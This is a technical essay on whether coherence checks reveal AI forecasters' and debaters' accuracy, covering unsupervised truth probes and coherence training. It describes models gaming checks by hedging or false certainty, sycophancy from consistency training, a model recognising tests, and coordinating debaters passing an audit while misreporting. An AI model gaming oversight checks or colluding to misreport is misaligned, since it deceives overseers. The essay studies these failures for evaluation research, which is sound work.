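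Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, applied this idea to groups of forecasters who each answered several related questions. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018), they found that weighting improved accuracy beyond what repair alone achieved. The earlier *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people whose answers seemed more credible made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than repair without weights did.

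In later work, *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* compared probabilities that people stated directly with probabilities derived from their judgments of how much more likely one event was than another. *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation* introduced a separate coherence test, whose scores could be used to weight forecasts on other subjects. Because the test is separate, contradictions on it don't add to the error of the forecasts, so any remaining correlation between coherence and accuracy must reflect something about the forecaster.

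This method doesn't depend on why coherent people are more accurate. Even if coherence and accuracy both come from intelligence or care, coherence is still a convenient sign of those traits, because checking it requires no record of past forecasts.

### Are abler models simply better at both?

The reason for any link between coherence and accuracy matters more when someone wants to use coherence to find errors or improve a model. If general ability causes both, a contradiction is evidence of the forecaster's overall quality but gives little indication of which forecast is wrong, and removing it may not make the forecasts more accurate.

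Paleka and colleagues accept that ability explains part of the correlation between coherence and accuracy. For comparison, they correlated Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. These correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, both lower than the correlations for all ten coherence checks together.

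If ability as measured by MMLU were the only link between incoherence and inaccuracy, the correlation between those two would equal the product of their separate correlations with MMLU. That product is at most 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The actual correlations were higher, at 0.62 to 0.85 on the platform questions and 0.49 to 0.66 on the news questions, depending on the metric. MMLU scores therefore can't explain all of the correlation, but this is a weak test because it covers only a dozen or so forecasters, and a measure closer to forecasting skill might explain more.

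The stock experiment also counts against the idea that coherence comes from general ability alone. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of far more capable ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training experiments suggest that learning to be accurate also makes a model somewhat more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise the GPT-5.1 forecasts and rewarded it only for accuracy and for staying close to the originals. Violations fell by 52% for the rule that the probabilities of exhaustive, mutually exclusive events must total 100%.

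The reverse effect, of coherence on accuracy, seems weaker. When Yuan and colleagues added a reward for coherence, violations fell by 86% instead of 52%, but accuracy stayed about the same. The Brier score improved by 9.3% with the extra reward and 9.7% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Much of the correlation between coherence and accuracy therefore probably comes from shared causes. Careful reasoning about evidence, for example, improves both, but a model doesn't reason more carefully just because it has been made more coherent.

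### What carries over to opponents

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models, the two sides' final probabilities of winning totalled 167% on average, when they should have totalled 100%. Adjusting each pair of probabilities to the nearest pair that totals 100% would have improved the debaters' average Brier score by at least 0.11, whichever side won. That improvement is nearly six times the gap between the best and worst Brier scores among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models.

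There is no good reason to assume that the correlation between a forecaster's coherence and its accuracy also holds for pairs of opponents. The check most like adding the opponents' probabilities is negation, which was an unreliable predictor of accuracy even within one forecaster.

The ability explanation is also hard to apply to opposing debaters. A capable model may contradict itself less, but a debater that gives itself 75% and its opponent 25% has no contradiction to remove. Making its own answers more coherent won't correct an error that comes from defending an assigned side. Asking related questions in one conversation worked well for single models, but it can't be done with opponents who have to answer separately.

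Private information can also explain a gap between opponents' probabilities, but it can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B gave incompatible answers about the same 60 stock returns. The closest parallel for a single forecaster is an agent that finds different web pages on different runs, because part of the gap between its answers may reflect different evidence.

Nobody appears to have tested the correlation for opponents. A test would require many pairs of debaters, each with enough contests to measure the pair's average sum gap and its accuracy. Researchers could then check whether pairs with smaller gaps forecast better than the arithmetic alone guarantees.

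## Which errors does the check miss?

Two opponents can both be badly wrong about a contest while their stated chances of winning add up to exactly one. This happens when they make the same mistake. If both overrate side A, A's number is too high and B's is too low by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. An auditor who adds the two numbers can therefore detect only errors that favour or harm each party's own side.

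### Splitting the errors

Let t be the true chance that A wins, meaning the best estimate anyone could make from all the evidence the two parties have between them. B's true chance is 1 − t. Each stated chance is the true chance plus an error:

a = t + e_A

b = (1 − t) + e_B

Adding the two and subtracting one removes t, so the sum gap is the sum of the errors:

a + b − 1 = e_A + e_B

An error is positive when a party overrates its own side. Errors include the effect of evidence the party lacks, so even a party that reasons perfectly can have an error.

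A's estimate of its own chance is a, and B's estimate of A's chance is 1 − b. The sum gap is the difference between these two estimates. Their midpoint is off by

s = (e_A − e_B) / 2

and s doesn't affect the sum gap at all. An auditor can therefore tell how far apart the two estimates are, but not how far their midpoint is from the truth.

Suppose A's true chance is 30%. The table compares five pairs of reports, with the Brier score each pair should expect on average.

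| Stated chances (A, B) | A's error | B's error | Total | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 70% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.210 |
| 70%, 30% | +40 points | −40 points | 100% | 0.370 |
| 45%, 85% | +15 points | +15 points | 130% | 0.233 |
| 50%, 50% | +20 points | −20 points | 100% | 0.250 |
| 30%, 100% | 0 | +30 points | 130% | 0.255 |

If the correct probabilities are 30% and 70%, parties who report 70% and 30% are each off by 40 points but still pass, because their probabilities sum to 100%. Parties who report 45% and 85% fail, although each is off by only 15 points. Adjusting their reports to the nearest coherent pair would give exactly 30% and 70%, while the much worse forecasts seem to need no correction.

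The same split applies to squared error. The pair's combined squared error exceeds that of perfect forecasts by half the square of the sum gap plus 2s², where s is the shared error. An auditor can calculate the first part, the guaranteed loss, without knowing the outcome. It makes up the whole excess of 0.045 for 45% and 85%. For 70% and 30%, the guaranteed loss is zero, and the whole excess of 0.32 comes from the shared error.

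Averaging over many contests doesn't reveal a shared error either. If both parties always overrate the chances of the side arguing for the motion by 40 points, their probabilities still add up to 100% in every contest, so the average total is also 100%.

### Which party is wrong?

When the two sides' probabilities add up to more than 100%, the total doesn't show which side's estimate is too high, or whether both are. Suppose A puts its own chance at 45% and B puts its own at 85%. A is right if its true chance is 45%, and B is right if A's true chance is 15%. If A's true chance is anywhere between those two figures, both estimates are too high.

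One party's exaggeration can therefore cast doubt on an accurate opponent. In the last row of the table, A reports its true chance of 30% and B claims certainty. An auditor who moved both to the nearest coherent pair would change A's number to 15% and B's to 85%. B's error would fall from 30 points to 15, but A's would rise from zero to 15. If the auditor penalised both for the gap, A would be penalised as much as B for B's exaggeration.

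Debates between copies of one model avoid this problem because both errors belong to the same model. Its copies win exactly half the time overall, so its average overestimate is half the average gap. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates between copies that bet privately, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave itself an average 76.7% chance of winning after its opening speeches, about 27 points too high. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43.3%, about 7 points too low.

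An auditor could have three different models debate each other in pairs. Suppose the two debaters' stated chances of winning add up to an average of 120% when A debates either B or C, and 140% when B debates C. If each model's average error is the same against every opponent, then A must be accurate on average, while B and C must each overestimate their chances by 20 points. That assumption may well be false, since a model might be more overconfident against an opponent it expects to beat.

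### Passing with no knowledge of the contest

If both parties always say 50%, they pass the check every time without knowing anything about the contest. When Prasad and Nguyen told debating copies of a model that their chance of winning was 50%, the two sides' opening probabilities added up correctly on average, but only because the prompt gave them that number. The debaters knew no more about the motion or their opponent's case than before.

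OpenAI's o3-mini answered exactly 50% all twelve times, so the two answers in each of its six debates added up to exactly 100%. Its answers were reasonable, since each copy wins half the time on average, but they gave no indication of which copy would win a particular debate. If the side opposing the motion won about 70% of these debates, as it did when different models met, answers of 30% and 70% would have passed the check equally well and had a better expected Brier score (0.21 instead of 0.25).

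The correct average also hid errors in opposite directions, so an auditor who pooled all the models would have found nothing wrong. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 13.6 points. GPT-4o mini averaged 57.1%, for a total of 114%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36.3%, for a total of about 73%.

Unfounded certainty can also pass the check, so rejecting answers near 50% would not solve the problem. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster whose forecasts are perfectly coherent because he is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Likewise, two opponents pass if A claims a 100% chance of winning and B claims a 0% chance, even if B then wins.

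### A search for truth that used the same test

The closest proven result concerns a single model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model internally represents as true without giving it any correct answers. They used the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to one, and also required confidence to rule out answers of 50%.

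Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and the average "No" activations from each "No" version. This makes it harder for the next step to rely simply on which word comes last.
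4. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. Call its two outputs p and q. Training minimises (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)², averaged over all the questions.
5. Answer "Yes" if the average of p and 1 − q is above 50%.

The first term in the training formula is the square of the sum gap. With that term alone, a probe could get a perfect score by always giving 50%. The second term adds a penalty, which is 0.25 in that case and zero only if one of the two probabilities is zero.

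The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across ten sets of questions and five language models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one answer. Similar probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt included wrong answers to earlier questions, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while the probe stayed above 82%.

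But the training formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations on each test set and reported the more accurate one. They also describe how one could in principle choose without correct answers, using statements joined with "and".

### Why almost anything passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy both requirements perfectly while tracking something unrelated to truth. The proof takes four steps:

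1. Choose any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others.
2. Consider a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability of h and the "No" version 1 − h.
3. The two probabilities always add up to one, so the first penalty is zero. One of them is always zero, so the second penalty is zero too.
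4. The probe therefore gets a perfect score, and its "answers" reveal only whether each question has an even number of letters.

A second theorem covers probes that don't have a perfect score. You can make any such probe give any list of answers by replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q wherever its answer differs from the list. This changes the sign of the sum gap but not its size, so its square stays the same. With a corrected version of the confidence penalty that treats 0 and 1 alike, the total score doesn't change either.

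The first proof also applies to opponents, with A's stated chance in place of p and B's in place of q. Two debaters pass the check every time if both are certain that the side whose name comes first in the alphabet will win.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple probe on a model's activations could be one of them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

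In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes predicted her wrong answers, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

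Something other than the sum rule may have made the original method work. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and uses no rule about probabilities. The two methods gave similar answers more often than their accuracy alone would explain.

They expect that adding more consistency rules won't solve the problem. A language model has to represent what different people believe in order to predict what they will write, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Two opposing debaters could therefore both repeat a popular misconception and still pass any number of logical checks.

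### What later methods have added

Newer methods get much better results without being given correct answers, but they rely mostly on something other than logical consistency. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of true-or-false labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can infer each label from all the others. They also penalise contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. They then train the model on the resulting labels.

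| Accuracy on | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The given labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and ordinary human ratings for the third. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, but on the helpful replies task the method almost always gave every example the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability is mostly responsible for the method's performance, and that logical consistency mainly prevents such uninformative solutions.

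Mutual predictability finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They use "coherence" differently, to mean how probable a pretrained model finds a whole set of answers taken together. They prove that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model's initial expectations are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. On this account, the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so if the training text contains a widespread error, the most coherent answers in this sense could easily contain it too.

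Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than whether the statements were correct. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic.

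Combining several predictors helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures could go unnoticed, because people would use such methods where they have no correct answers to compare against. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reformulates contrast-consistent search as an eigenvalue problem, which provides a partial diagnostic. The eigenvalues indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature, so they might show that several features are competing, but they don't identify which one corresponds to truth.

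### How much do models' errors overlap?

The check misses more when opposing parties share more of their errors. Suppose neither party has any role bias, and A's and B's estimates of A's chance have errors x and y. The sum gap is then x − y. If both errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of ρ, the gap has a standard deviation of 20√(2(1 − ρ)) points. That is 28 points when the errors are independent, 9 when their correlation is 0.9, and zero when they are identical, even though each party is equally inaccurate in all three cases.

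Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure overstates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro measured each error as the difference between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. Two perfect forecasters would give identical probabilities, so their errors on this measure would have a correlation of 1 even though neither made a mistake.

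All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 11.8 points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude and 14.0 for Gemini, which is a better sign of shared error. If GPT-4o had argued for "yes" and Gemini for "no" with the same estimates, their totals would have averaged 97.8%. An auditor would have seen a gap of about two points from 100%, even though GPT-4o was overrating its side by about 12 points and Gemini was underrating its side by about 14.

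Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is inevitable when there are only a few options, but the overlap made majority voting less effective. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

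Models from different developers also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend when it compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers. Because more accurate models also make fewer errors, they don't necessarily share more errors in total.

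Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated these two effects. They had pairs of models judge complementary claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept false claims at rates of p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

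Gorbett and colleagues used one type of probe on models' activations and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If each model accepted 20% of false claims, two models would both accept 9.8% of them at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second. The actual shares were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, models from different families shared slightly more errors than models from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing opponents from different developers matters less than choosing accurate ones.

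The experiment also measured how many shared errors a consistency check can find. A model that accepts both claims about 61 and 72 must be wrong about one of them, and the check can detect this without knowing which. But if the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, its answers are consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from correct answers. After a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes", contradictions in their own answers revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. No consistency check could find the rest, because those answers were consistent.

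The range for probes was 5% to 77%. Gorbett and colleagues explain that a probe trained to give consistent answers to complementary claims rarely contradicts itself, so the check misses almost all of its remaining errors.

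## What happens when models are trained to be coherent?

Training a model to be coherent makes it pass more coherence checks, but it doesn't reliably make it more accurate. So a check that separates good forecasters from poor ones among ordinary models can stop doing so once developers train models to pass it.

Suppose half of a group of forecasters are good and half are poor. At first, 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones pass a coherence check, so a forecaster that passes has an 80% chance of being good. Developers then train every forecaster on the check until 95% of each kind pass. A forecaster that passes now has a 50% chance of being good, so the check can't be used to tell good forecasters from poor ones.

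The check worked at first because careful reasoning tends to produce both coherence and accuracy. But a model gets the same reward for coherence however it achieves it, and answering 50% to everything is easier than reasoning carefully. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could therefore exploit a consistency score during training. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

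### Correcting forecasts without changing the model

Paleka and colleagues tested a mild kind of optimisation that leaves the model itself alone. Their *ArbitrageForecaster* corrects a model's answers in four steps:

1. Take a question and generate a logically related one. For the negation rule, "Will A win?" leads to "Will A fail to win?"
2. Ask the model each question separately.
3. Replace the answers with the coherent set that a trader would move them to for the largest guaranteed profit. If the answers are 50% and 60%, they become about 45% and 55%.
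4. Report the corrected probability for the original question.

One round of correction doesn't guarantee coherence. If a model answers 50%, 60% and 70% to three wordings of a question, correcting the first with the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second with the third gives about 65%, so the first two answers are still ten points apart. Repeating the procedure on the corrected forecasts narrows the gap, but Paleka and colleagues estimated that using all ten rules would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four, even with the cheap model GPT-4o mini. They therefore tested only a few rules.

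The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the news questions after four rounds. The first five rows give average violations on the logarithmic metric. Lower values are better in every row.

| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation rule | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase rule | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
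| Expected evidence rule | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Conditional rule | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Every version became more consistent with the rules it used. But correcting for negation more than doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The Brier score worsened to 0.204 after one round, while negation violations kept falling for two more rounds.

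This is consistent with the guaranteed gain from a coherent correction, which applies only to the combined score on a question and its negation. ArbitrageForecaster reports only the answer to the original question, and that answer gets worse if the model handles negated questions badly.

The expected evidence version did better, improving both the Brier score and average consistency across all ten rules. Its extra questions about a second event may have helped by making the model consider relevant information, and Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model that simply thinks about the same questions before answering. They conclude that ArbitrageForecaster doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with the rules it wasn't built on.

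A rule's correlation with accuracy also poorly predicted the effect of optimising for it. On these news questions, violations of the expected evidence rule had almost no correlation with Brier scores across models, but correcting for that rule gave the best Brier score in the table.

### The case for a coherence penalty

Andrews proposes penalising arbitrage profit in training, so that a model loses reward whenever a bettor could profit from its answers. The argument relies on representation theorems, such as de Finetti's, which show that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if some belief or goal could explain it. Zero arbitrage profit rules out every contradiction among the answers the model gave, whereas a penalty for breaking the negation rule leaves it free to break the conditional rule.

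Andrews also suggests using a second model to search for questions likely to expose contradictions, and proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices. The paper contains no training experiment. Andrews recommends the penalties for measurement and as a supplement to other training signals.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that standard training can't detect a contradiction between two answers that each look reasonable, because it scores each answer separately. They propose a function that scores several answers together, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Developers could require consistency outright, add the score to the usual training objective with a chosen weight, or push the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers.

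Their paper also presents an argument, not an experiment. They warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, so consistency training shouldn't be used alone. They cite an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in models built to study such problems.

Pres and colleagues expect more consistent models to be easier to oversee, because deception is harder to keep up across many related questions. But they acknowledge that strong consistency training might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it.

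*Self-CTRL* (2026), a related project by some of the same researchers, trains models to describe their own behaviour correctly. In its main example, a model's stated rule doesn't match how it responds to a request. Training can fix the mismatch by changing the response or by relaxing the rule. Either change makes the model consistent, but a developer may want only one of them.

According to Andrews, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding consistency rewards to other training signals for forecasting.

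### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy trained models with a Dutch book penalty. In the full version of the method, a trader looks for bets against the model's probabilities that guarantee a profit, and the model loses reward in proportion to that profit. The trader is "bounded", meaning each set of bets can involve only a few logically related claims, which keeps the calculation manageable.

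The first experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A control version was trained only to answer factual questions correctly. The other had the same training plus a penalty for giving inconsistent answers to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format.

The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations, but two of the four runs became coherent without tracking the truth, and their accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure: probabilities that were all near 50%, and extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but mostly unrelated to the facts.

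A second experiment added a Brier score penalty on claims whose truth was known. The table gives averages over four runs of each version in the first experiment and ten in the second.

| | Control, first experiment | With trader penalty | Control, second experiment | With trader and Brier penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit on negations | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Arbitrage profit across formats | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
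| Accuracy on facts | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of reasoning | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

With both penalties, the model became coherent with little or no loss of accuracy, and eight of the ten runs met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The Brier penalty may not be the only cause of these results, because the second experiment also kept the best checkpoint from each run. The combined training also reduced violations of a rule it hadn't targeted, about chains such as "A is older than B, and B is older than C".

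Another comparison separated the effects of the two penalties. The Brier penalty alone cut the arbitrage profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, but only the trader penalty reduced contradictions between formats.

The method was less stable on a larger model. With the same settings, one of four runs on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved.

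Even before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had almost no measured incoherence within a single question format, but it was also nearly certain about most of its answers. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence was "confident degeneration" rather than good calibration.

### Penalising predictable changes of mind

The rising confidence of Prasad and Nguyen's debaters broke a rule of coherence known as the *martingale property*. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the property in a single model by asking it to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. If θₙ stands for the model's probabilities after n answers, the property requires

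E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n answers] = θₙ

for every later step k. The probabilities may change, but the average change must be zero.

On a question from a test of common sense, Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This drift largely disappeared when the prompt included five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues then trained models with a loss that penalises drift, and report that this substantially reduced drift and improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

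If this training carried over to debates, it could remove drift as a warning sign without correcting the error behind it. Two debaters who each say 83% throughout show no drift, but their probabilities total 166%. Kim and colleagues' models were reacting to their own earlier answers, not to an opponent's arguments, so the effect on debaters is unknown.

### Training on outcomes instead

Coherence can also improve when training doesn't reward it. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended on whether the answers were right and how well the stated probabilities matched the outcomes, but not on consistency between questions.

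They then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on events up to 2028. The average violation fell from 0.031 to 0.026 on the logarithmic metric, or about 15%, and by 4% on the frequentist metric. These figures come from the detailed results in the appendix. The main text instead gives much larger reductions of 44% and 19%.

The improvement was uneven. On the logarithmic metric, violations fell by 75% for the "and" rule and 67% for the consequence rule, but rose by 46% for the negation rule, from 0.043 to 0.063. Negation is the rule most like adding two opponents' chances of winning, so better forecasting may not improve the kind of coherence that matters most for this audit. Negation violations may have risen because most of the training questions were open-ended, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The model named one answer and gave its probability, so it had little practice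 with yes-or-no questions.

Outcome rewards can also encourage empty answers. When Chandak and colleagues used a version of the Brier score as the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. At that confidence, a wrong answer brings almost no penalty and a correct one brings little reward. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4%.

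### What a pass is worth after training

An auditor should give more weight to coherence that comes from training for accuracy than to coherence that developers rewarded directly. When the reward depended only on outcomes, a model probably became more coherent through changes that also improved its forecasts. A model rewarded for coherence could have become more coherent by hedging, by being certain without good reason, or by learning the form of the test.

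In the training experiment by Yuan and colleagues, adding a coherence reward removed many more contradictions but left accuracy about the same. Rewarding coherence directly could therefore mislead an auditor who ranked the two models by coherence, because the one with the extra reward would seem much better.

A coherence score therefore means little unless the auditor knows how developers trained the model. Testing the model on rules and wordings that weren't in its training can still be informative. ArbitrageForecaster's negation version looked nine times better on the negation rule, but testing it on the conditional rule would have exposed the problem. When Dragonevskiy tested a second model, Phi-3.5, on a new phrasing of negation, the model's arbitrage profit rose from almost zero to 0.005. That was still far below the control's 0.126, so most of the improvement carried over.

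Developers could also train on new checks, especially if they automate the search for new checks. Dragonevskiy replaced the fixed trader with one that had to learn which bets were profitable, and added decoy bets that could never guarantee a profit. The trader learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, up from about 50%. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a model to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world, though that picture could still be wrong.

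A failed check still means that a model's probabilities contradict each other, even if developers trained the model to be coherent. In that case, it is also a sign that the training didn't fully work.

None of these experiments trained opposing debaters. Penalizing each debater for contradicting itself wouldn't close a sum gap between two debaters who are already self-consistent. Training debaters on who won could shrink the gap as a by-product, because calibrated opponents' chances must total 100% on average. Penalizing the gap directly would also shrink it, but the debaters could satisfy the penalty by adjusting to each other without becoming more accurate.

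## Can parties who coordinate pass the check?

Two opponents can pass the check by coordinating their reports to match, even if the reports are false, and a penalty on the sum gap gives them a reason to do this. Scoring reports against outcomes can make honesty the best choice for parties who act separately, but if they act together, scoring only limits how far their reports move from the truth.

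### Every matching pair is an equilibrium

Suppose an auditor scores debaters A and B only on whether their stated chances of winning, a and b, fit together. Each debater loses points equal to the square of the sum gap, (a + b − 1)². If A says 75%, B loses points unless it says 25%. Likewise, if B says 25%, A loses points unless it says 75%. The pair is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither debater can improve its score by changing only its own report.

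By the same reasoning, B's only best reply to any report r from A is 1 − r, so the equilibria are exactly the pairs (r, 1 − r). If A's true chance is 30%, then 30% and 70% is an equilibrium, but so is 90% and 10%. Neither pair is penalized, so the penalty gives the debaters no reason to prefer the true one. Increasing the penalty for gaps doesn't change which pairs are equilibria.

Opponents can produce matching probabilities by exchanging messages and agreeing on a number before they report. Neither then has a reason to break the agreement, because doing so would create a gap between their probabilities.

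Parties can pass the check without exchanging messages if they share a convention. Answering 50% is an obvious convention because it treats both sides alike, and the copies of o3-mini that always answered 50% would have received no penalty. A convention can also depend on something both parties can see, such as which side opposes the motion.

Shared training can make the debaters' reports match even without messages or a convention. Suppose training repeatedly adjusts each report to reduce the squared gap between their sum and 100%. This penalty depends only on the sum, so each adjustment moves both reports by the same amount. Debaters who start at 90% and 60% end at 65% and 35%, even if A's true chance is 20%. Opponents can also share errors by accident, but here the penalty creates the match. Keeping the debaters from communicating would prevent an explicit agreement, but not a convention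 or a match produced by training.

### What outcomes add

Now suppose the auditor also scores each report against the result, if there is one. Let f be the weight of this score, which is the chance that a question resolves multiplied by the points that a squared error of one would cost. Let λ be the weight of the coherence penalty, and suppose both debaters believe that A's chance of winning is P. Leaving out constants that neither can affect, their expected losses are:

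- for A, λ(a + b − 1)² + f(a − P)²
- for B, λ(a + b − 1)² + f(b − (1 − P))²

In equilibrium, neither debater can reduce its loss by changing its report slightly, so both derivatives are zero:

λ(a + b − 1) + f(a − P) = 0

λ(a + b − 1) + f(b − 1 + P) = 0

Adding the two equations gives (2λ + f)(a + b − 1) = 0. If f is positive, a + b must equal 1. The equations then give a = P and b = 1 − P, so the truth is the only equilibrium, however small f is.

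A coalition can still do better by misreporting. Suppose the two debaters together gain g for each unit of probability by which they shift their reports towards A. They might both benefit, for example, if a reader thinks A's case is strong. They report P + d and 1 − P − d, so the sum gap stays at zero. They gain gd, and each expects to lose fd² in accuracy. Their net gain, gd − 2fd², is largest when

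d = g / (4f).

The coherence penalty doesn't appear in this formula, so increasing it has no effect on the coalition. If g is 0.02 and f is 0.1, the shift is 5 percentage points, so when the true chance is 30%, the parties report 35% and 65%. At the same g, the shift would be 25 points if f were 0.02 and one point if f were 0.5.

These results assume that the parties can't tell which questions will resolve. If they can, f is zero for the questions that won't. On those questions, every matching pair is an equilibrium again, and a coalition with anything to gain would shift its reports to 0% or 100%.

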